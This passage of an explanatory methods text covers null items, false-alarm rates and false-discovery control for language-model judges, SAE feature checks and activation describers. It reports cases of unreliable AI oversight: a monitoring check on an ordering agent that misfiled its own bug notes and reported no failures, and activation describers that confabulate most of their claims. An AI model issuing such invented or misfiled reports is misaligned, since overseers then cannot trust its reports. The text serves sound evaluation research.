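*False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* states the assumption behind the method, that "target and decoy false positives are equally likely." Using null items for features requires the same assumption. If researchers can't make perfect decoys, Käll and colleagues recommend decoys that overstate the error rate rather than understate it.

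Proteomics researchers also test whether the promised error rates hold. In an entrapment experiment, they add sequences that can't be in the sample, for example from another species, and let the program treat them as real. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, found three common ways of evaluating such experiments. One was invalid, one gave only a lower bound on the error rate, and the third was valid but had little statistical power. According to *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, their framework showed that many leading programs don't control the error rate accurately.

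A feature study could include a similar check. The researcher would set the threshold with one batch of null items and hide a second batch, made in a different way, among the features. If 3 of these hidden items end up among 80 accepted findings, she can't conclude that only 3 findings are false, because features without a signal get through too. The hidden items give only a lower bound on the number of false findings, so the check can reveal a bad threshold but can't prove that a threshold is good.

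### What a second judge adds

Requiring two judges to accept a feature removes fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent, because both judges see the same excerpts.

Researchers have measured this dependence in panels of language models, using tasks with known answers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

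independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A unanimous verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

Using more varied judges helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

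A researcher can use null items to measure the effect of a second judge without assuming independence. She counts how many null items both judges accept. Suppose each judge accepts 15 of 50 null items, with 10 accepted by both. The joint false-alarm rate is then 0.20, not the 0.09 expected under independence. If both judges accept 34 of the 40 features with a signal, they will also both accept about 12 of the 60 without one. About 26 percent of the features they both accept are then wrong, compared with about 33 percent for one judge and 14 percent for two independent judges.

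The same approach works for average ratings, majority votes and any other rule, as long as the null items go through exactly the same procedure as the features.

### Controlling false discoveries about a model's behavior

Researchers also search for patterns in a model's behavior without looking at its features. An AI agent might propose, for example, that a model writes longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. The agent can propose hundreds of such patterns, and some will appear to hold by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCO, a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

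Each proposed pattern has a null hypothesis, such as "the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20 percent of the time". Rejecting it counts as a discovery. DISCO repeats the following steps until it has used up a fixed number of queries:

1. The agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. It sends the model a batch of new prompts.
3. A statistical test turns the answers into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
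4. The method converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's earlier e-values.
5. It stops testing the hypothesis once the product reaches a ceiling or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of rounds.

An e-value works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the balance is at most $1 on average, so a large balance is evidence against it. A p-value p can be converted to an e-value with the formula E = κp^(κ−1), where κ is fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and multiplying by the e-value from a second such result gives 25.

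At the end, the method ranks all K hypotheses by their e-values and keeps the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (αk)

Here α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With ten hypotheses and α = 0.10, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, but five discoveries need only 20 each. Testing more hypotheses raises these thresholds.

#### The guarantee and its conditions

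Earlier versions of this procedure required researchers to fix the largest possible K in advance. If they allowed for 50 hypotheses and tested only 10, every discovery needed five times as much evidence as it would have with K set to 10. DISCO uses the number actually tested, which would normally break the mathematical guarantee because an agent could keep adding or dropping hypotheses depending on the results. In its standard form, DISCO therefore shows the agent that chooses hypotheses only a rough category for each e-value, and none of the model's answers.

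The guarantee also requires that the p-values have a known distribution when the null hypothesis is true, and that the model's answers don't depend on earlier queries. The version in the main experiments adds the condition that no false hypothesis reaches the ceiling. Madras and colleagues calculate that this holds about 97 percent of the time.

#### Results

They tested the method on two text tasks and three image tasks, such as finding prompts for which a model draws mostly right-handed people. Both the agents and the models under study were large generative models. To check each discovery, they sent 100 new queries and tested whether the behavior recurred. All methods had the same query budget, and α was 0.10. The table shows averages per run for some of the methods.

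| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Text: estimated false share | Images: reported | Images: replicated | Images: estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no statistical test | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| The same agent with an e-value filter | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Repeated testing with K fixed in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0% |
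| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

The estimated false share can be lower than the share that failed to replicate, because 100 queries may miss a weak but real effect. Agents that relied on their own judgment did badly. When researchers asked the model about its own behavior in the text tasks, an estimated 93 percent of the resulting claims were false. Adding the e-value filter to such methods removed most false discoveries, but also removed 36 percent of the true ones on average. DISCO avoided most of that loss, except in a task about drawing symmetrical patterns, where it found only about one behavior per run.

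A simpler method, which accepted any hypothesis with an e-value above 10, did about as well as DISCO on the text tasks and nearly as well on the images. It isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit, and it exceeded the limit in a simulation where real patterns were rare.

#### Two meanings of "null"

The nulls in DISCO are hypotheses about how often a model does something, not decoy items for a judge to rate. The method protects against mistaking a chance run of answers for a pattern, but not against errors in classifying those answers. Suppose a judge wrongly detects hedging in 30 percent of answers that contain none. A model that never hedges will then appear to hedge 30 percent of the time. If the null hypothesis is a rate of at most 20 percent, more queries will make a false discovery more likely. Null items would reveal the judge's error, and the researcher could then raise the 20 percent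 limit to allow for it.

The two methods can also be combined for features. Null items help select features worth describing, and each description then becomes a hypothesis to test on new texts. For example, the hypothesis might be that a feature activates on more than half of texts about court cases.

### Findings that pass a null check and fail a later test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses candidates that are empty by design to test acceptance rules that use a formula instead of a judge.

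| What the rule accepts | Null candidates accepted |
|---|---|
| A simplified physical model that predicts its own future | 47 of 72 |
| A mapping between two language models with a high similarity score | 12 of 20 |
| The same for protein models | 12 of 15 |
| An SAE feature whose activations strongly favor one next token | 0 of 16 |

A simplified model that turns every state into zero can pass the first rule, because the future it has to predict is also zero and its prediction is therefore perfect. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. The similarity rule fails because one of its two scores compares the activations of the two networks and ignores the proposed mapping, so a randomly rotated mapping keeps that score. In these cases, a second test, which checked whether the model or mapping preserved what it was supposed to, rejected all the null candidates.

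The rule for SAE features looks much better. It finds the token that follows a feature's activations unusually often, and accepts the feature if that token is more than four times as common there as elsewhere. None of the 16 null candidates scored above 1.2, but the paper concedes that this set "tests little". The tested features were the 150 highest-scoring from each of four SAEs, whereas the null candidates were not selected for high scores. Even with 16 independent null candidates and no false alarms, f could be as high as 17 percent.

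#### Removing the feature

The researchers next tested whether the model uses these features to predict the tokens associated with them. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. A feature passed if predictions of its own token worsened significantly more than other predictions. For comparison, they removed other features from the same layer that were about equally active but associated with different tokens.

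Of the 600 selected features, 191 could not be tested because their token was too rare in the test texts. For 118 of these, the token was "send" from the name Townsend, and all its occurrences in the selection texts came from one article. Another four had no suitable comparison feature. Of the remaining 405, 183 passed and 222 failed, although all had cleared the rule that rejected every null candidate. The pass rate was 45 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the comparison features, so the rule picks out features with specific effects much more often than chance. The researchers changed several parts of the analysis after a first run, but that run gave a similar result, with pass rates of 46 percent for the selected features and 7 percent for the comparison features.

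#### How many effects the test misses

A feature can also fail because the test isn't sensitive enough. The researchers therefore ran a positive control, similar to the known-signal items used to measure a judge's hit rate. For each token, they calculated the direction in the activations that most directly raises its probability and removed that direction instead of the feature.

The control worked for the two SAEs on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, where the test detected 90 percent of these directions. In the larger Pythia-410M, removing the direction harmed other predictions more than those of the intended token for 19 percent of the directions in one layer and 93 percent in the other. The control therefore can't show how sensitive the test is on that model.

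In the smaller model, 40 percent of the features passed and none of the comparison features did. If we treat the test as a judge with h = 0.90 and f = 0, the corrected share is about 44 percent. So the test's misses account for only a few of the failures, unless real features are harder to detect than the control directions, which seems quite possible.

In a second test, the researchers activated features in places where they were normally inactive. This made the feature's token easier to predict for 65 percent of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the first test. Thirty percent passed neither test. The second test had no comparison features, so some of those 100 may be false positives.

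#### What the null check leaves open

If a feature's rating passes a threshold set with null items, the rating is less likely to be due to chance or to the judge imagining a pattern. The feature may still have no effect on the model's predictions, which only an intervention can test. Its description may also be wrong even though the pattern is real. For example, if all 20 excerpts come from court reports, a judge may correctly notice this and write "court cases" when the feature actually responds to numbered paragraphs.

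Null items can't reveal that mistake, because the judge is right that the excerpts have something in common. The researcher has to write new texts that separate the two explanations, such as a rental contract with numbered paragraphs and a trial retold as a bedtime story. If the feature activates on the contract and not on the trial, "court cases" is the wrong description.

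## Using null items with language-model judges

A language model can judge a thousand null items in less time than a person needs for thirty, so a researcher can measure its false-alarm rate f much more precisely. If f is near 20 percent, the margin of error is 2.5 points with 1,000 null items, compared with 14 points with 30. The corrected share of features with a signal also becomes more precise. For the judge in the running example, the margin of error on that share was 0.24 with 100 features, 30 null items and 30 items with a known signal. With 1,000 features, 1,000 null items and the same 30 known items, it shrinks to 0.09. More than half of the remaining variance then comes from the known items, so it is worth adding more of them.

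Human judges become stricter when a session contains many null items. If a language-model judge receives each item in a separate call, the other items can't affect its verdict, so half of the items or more can be null.

Asking the model about the same item several times adds little, because most of its errors are caused by the item and recur in every call. If the errors of three calls correlate at 0.9, the calls give about as much information as 1.07 independent verdicts. *Catching One in Five* cites work by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) in which repeated sampling didn't help language models find errors in text. Three hundred calls therefore give a better estimate of f with 300 null items than with 100 items judged three times each.

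A prompt that demands a label forces a language model, like a person, to give false alarms on null items. If every label counts as a positive verdict, the false-alarm rate f is close to 100 percent. Allowing the answer "no clear concept" should lower f, but some models rarely reject anything even when they can. *Catching One in Five* cites a study by Jain and colleagues (2025) that found true-negative rates below 25 percent, which means false-alarm rates above 75 percent.

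### A procedure for model judges

1. Record the exact model version, prompt and temperature with every batch of verdicts.
2. Include null items in every batch, in the same template as the real items.
3. Offer "no clear concept" as an answer, and ask for the verdict before the description. A model that has already written a description may be more likely to accept the item.
4. Send one item per call, with no earlier items or verdicts in the prompt.
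5. Judge each null item once, and spend any spare calls on new null items.
6. Keep a fixed set of null items and run it again after any change of prompt or model.

The last step matters because f is specific to the model and prompt. A new model version may report patterns more readily, and replacing "a clear theme" with "any theme" in the prompt may lower the criterion. Small wording changes greatly affected the false-alarm rates of steered models that reported on their own activations.

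Using the same null items before and after a change makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version accepts 100 of 500 null items. The new version accepts 50 that the old one rejected and rejects 20 that the old one accepted, so f rises from 20 to 26 percent. The margin on this 6-point rise is about 3 points, compared with about 5 points if each version had judged a different set of 500.

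### A blinded rating of 75 features

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used two language models to rate features from three SAEs trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. One was a standard SAE. The other two, called expander SAEs, save storage by limiting each feature's direction to 7 or 200 of the 512 activation dimensions.

The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rated 25 features per SAE, chosen so that all three samples had similar firing rates. Each display showed the 15 top-activating excerpts with the relevant token highlighted. A random code replaced everything that could identify the SAE. The judges rated coherence from 1 to 5 and either gave a label of one to three words or answered "no clear concept". Each model judged every display three times at temperature zero.

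This design includes blinding, matched samples and a way to reject a feature, but the described procedure has no null displays, so f is unknown. The table shows how the lower bound on the share of features with a signal would change with f, using the correction formula with h = 1.

| SAE | Mean coherence | Features with a label | Lower bound if f = 0.30 | Lower bound if f = 0.50 | Lower bound if f = 0.80 |
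|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expander, 200 dimensions | 3.72 | 96% | 94% | 92% | 80% |
| Expander, 7 dimensions | 2.83 | 84% | 77% | 68% | 20% |

If f is the same for all three SAEs, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.84, the lowest share of labeled features. Mendoza-Smith concludes that the features limited to 7 dimensions are different from the standard ones but still meaningful, partly because 84 percent of them received a label. This conclusion is reasonable if f is 0.30, but if f is 0.80, perhaps only a fifth of the features carry a signal.

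The 100 percent in the first row comes from 25 labels for 25 features, so the true positive rate could be as low as 89 percent. At an f of 0.80, the lower bound would then be about 44 percent. The samples are too small to establish that the SAEs differ in their share of labeled features. Even with no real difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 25 against 21 about one time in nine.

The coherence ratings separate the SAEs better, with 95 percent intervals of 3.21 to 3.96 for the standard SAE and 2.43 to 3.27 for the 7-dimension one. But interpreting the 7-dimension SAE's average rating of 2.83 also requires a baseline. If null displays averaged 1.5, the 7-dimension features would score 1.3 points above them and the standard features 2.1. If null displays averaged 2.5, the differences would be 0.3 and 1.1, and the 7-dimension features would score barely higher than meaningless ones.

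The two models' coherence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the features, so it would be the same if one model gave every feature an extra point. It therefore can't show whether either model is too lenient.

The description of the procedure gives no rule for combining the six answers per feature into one label, and the choice of rule also affects f. If each model labels 30 percent of null displays and their errors are independent, f is 9 percent when both models must give a label and 51 percent when a label from either is enough.

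The study could have included null displays without making any more calls. It used 450 calls, but one call per model and feature would have needed only 150. With the other 300, both models could have judged 150 null displays, enough to estimate f to within about 6 points.

To test whether the expander SAEs' features were new, Mendoza-Smith compared the tokens on which each feature fires with those of features from standard SAEs. For the 7-dimension SAE, 85 percent of features had no close match. But 97 percent of random token sets of the same size also had no close match, so a high percentage is expected for rare features. Excerpts around 15 tokens from one of these random sets would make a null display equivalent to shuffled activations.

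### Errors in grading steered answers

A researcher can calculate f without making null items when people label a sample of real outputs. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models that take spoken questions to refuse harmful requests. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B language model then judged whether each answer was unsafe. To check this kind of grading, annotators labeled 500 answers without knowing the judge's verdict, which model had answered, or whether it was steered. The sample covered five models with and without steering, and included answers to deliberate attacks.

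| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Humans: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |

The judge's hit rate was 98.4 percent and its false-alarm rate 13.7 percent, with a margin of about 4 points. It agreed with the annotators on 90.8 percent of the answers, but that figure does not show that most of its errors were false alarms.

In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then added harmless material on the topic, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention. Judging these answers again would probably produce the same errors. A clearer instruction might help, but f would have to be measured again. Null items for this judge should include refusals followed by safety advice, because one-line refusals alone would make f look close to zero.

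For the same reason, the 13.7 percent doesn't apply to every set of answers. In a test with 520 harmful requests, the judge flagged only 0.58 percent of one steered model's answers, so f must have been far lower there, probably because the model mostly refused without adding anything.

Lin and colleagues argue that the judge overestimates how often attacks succeed, so the benefit of steering is, if anything, underestimated. With the sample's error rates, the first claim holds unless more than about 89 percent of the answers are unsafe. The second claim also requires f to be similar with and without steering.

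On their main test set, the judge flagged 51.6 percent of the unsteered answers from one model and 10.8 percent of the steered ones, a difference of 41 points. Suppose that f was 25 percent without steering and 5 percent with it, because the steered model gave shorter refusals. The true rates would then be about 36 and 6 percent, a difference of 30 points. Steering would still help a great deal, but the judge's figures would overstate the benefit. Calculating f separately for the steered and unsteered answers in the labeled sample would show whether it differs between them.

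### A judge that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, from June 2026, an automatic check monitored an AI agent that took food and drink orders. The check reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because the check flagged nothing, p is zero, and the correction can't give a share above zero for any judge that does better than chance.

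The language model behind the check had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The part of the software that reported failures did not use these scores and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. Sending a few conversations with known defects through the whole system would have exposed the fault.

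The researchers didn't measure f for the model's notes, and it may have been high. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations and between them found defects in 16, or 20 percent. If that sample is typical of the 220, the model wrote notes on about 46 percent of the conversations without a defect, assuming it caught every defect, and on more if it missed any. Both figures could be too high, because the reviewers probably missed some defects.

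The missing false-alarm rate, f, also matters when the check does report failures. In the paper's example, a check with a hit rate of 0.20 reports failures in 10 percent of conversations. The true share of conversations with failures is 50 percent if f is zero, but 33 percent if f is 0.05.

### Human and model verdicts on the same features

Researchers often justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared a model judge with human judges on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. Each judge saw five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and had to pick out the one that didn't, called the intruder. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20 percent of the time.

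The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were mostly lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

A judge can be much worse than people at picking the right text and still agree with them about which features are clearer. Llama 3.1 8B picked correctly 27 percent of the time, barely above guessing, yet its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human scores.

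The intruder task can also contain unintended clues. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the tokens that activated the feature in the four activating texts, but highlighted random tokens in the intruder. A judge might therefore spot the intruder by its odd highlighting without understanding the feature. If people and models use the same clue, their scores will still correlate. A suitable null set would contain five unrelated texts, four with highlights on the kinds of words that activate real features and one with random highlights. Any accuracy above 20 percent would then come from the highlighting.

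A model's baseline can also be below the guessing rate. In one variation, all five texts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When the intruder activated the feature more strongly than the others, Llama 3.1 70B was right only about 13 percent of the time, so it must have systematically favored one of the other texts.

When most of the real features are meaningful, agreement between judges on yes-or-no verdicts about them is weak evidence about f. For example, a person and a model could both have a hit rate of 0.90 even though f is 0.10 for the person and 0.40 for the model.

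| Items judged | Person accepts | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 features, 80 with a signal | 74 | 80 |
| 100 features, 20 with a signal | 26 | 50 |
| 100 null items | 10 | 40 |

On the first set, the person and the model could agree on 94 of the 100 features, which most researchers would consider excellent. If researchers then use the model alone on the second set, it will accept nearly twice as many features as the person would. The null items show this difference directly, so both judges should see them.

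### Models that describe activations

Some language models translate another model's activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations inserted into their prompts, for example whether the text that produced them had positive sentiment. In a natural language autoencoder, one model, the verbalizer, describes an activation without being asked a question, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer's reward depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

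These describers produce findings rather than just judging evidence that a researcher shows them, and they can invent those findings. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in four publicly released autoencoders. A language model split each description into claims and checked them against the text that had produced the activation. Another test measured how well a reader model could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

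| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own by the same method, between 78 and 84 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell.

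The grader's mistakes can't explain such high rates. If it wrongly rejected one in ten supported claims, correcting for that would lower the lowest figure only from 76 to 74 percent. A more serious limitation is that the grader compared the claims with the text, not with the activation, so it could count a correct claim about what the model was about to write as unsupported.

These percentages give the share of a describer's claims that are wrong, not its false-alarm rate, f. To measure f, a researcher must count how often the describer reports a concept when that concept is absent.

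#### Why good reconstruction doesn't prevent invention

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training reward measures whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it is true. A wrong name can help the reconstructor if it reliably appears with activations of a certain kind. In Lek and colleagues' training runs, a combined measure of invented claims and poor writing rose as reconstruction improved.

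Another describer shows the same gap between identifying activations and describing them. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study by Chalnev found that its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at detecting what they contained.

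A researcher can test a claim by intervening on the model. In a case that Šekrst and Geld discuss, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme, but repeating the test for every claim would take too much work.

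#### Tests without a signal

A brief search found no published test that gave a describer random or shuffled activations and counted the concepts it reported. The closest result is in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes how a model's activations change after fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model had its own correct word, so the researchers could count how often that word appeared in descriptions of the other models. Most words rarely appeared there, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions for which another word was correct.

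The counting method raises this figure, because a mention in any of four samples was enough. If the samples were independent, a rate of 12 percent per sample would produce 40 percent overall. Even so, if the describer mentioned "book" in 60 percent of cases for the model whose word was "book", an f of 0.40 would mean that only about a third of those cases had to involve real detection. Each word therefore needs its own f, since an average over all words would hide the problem with "book".

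Tests with random activations would be easy to add. Karvonen and colleagues rescale every inserted vector to match the length of the activation already at that position, so a random vector wouldn't stand out by its length. Rescaling also creates a risk when the inserted vector is the difference between two models' activations. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, that difference would be mostly noise, but the describer would receive it at the same length as a meaningful difference.

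Three kinds of null item would cover most uses:

- A random vector, to find out which concepts the describer reports when there is nothing to read.
- The activation from a different text, to find out how often a concept comes up by default.
- The difference between a model and a copy fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, to test claims about what special training changed.

The describer should be able to answer that it recognizes nothing. If its training never included that answer, it will probably describe every random vector, and the researcher will have to calculate f separately for each concept.

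Asking the describer how confident it is won't replace these tests. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to recover secret words from fine-tuned models, and found that the oracles' stated confidence gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated measure. But an oracle may also repeat a default answer such as "book", so the researcher should compare that agreement with the agreement on random vectors.
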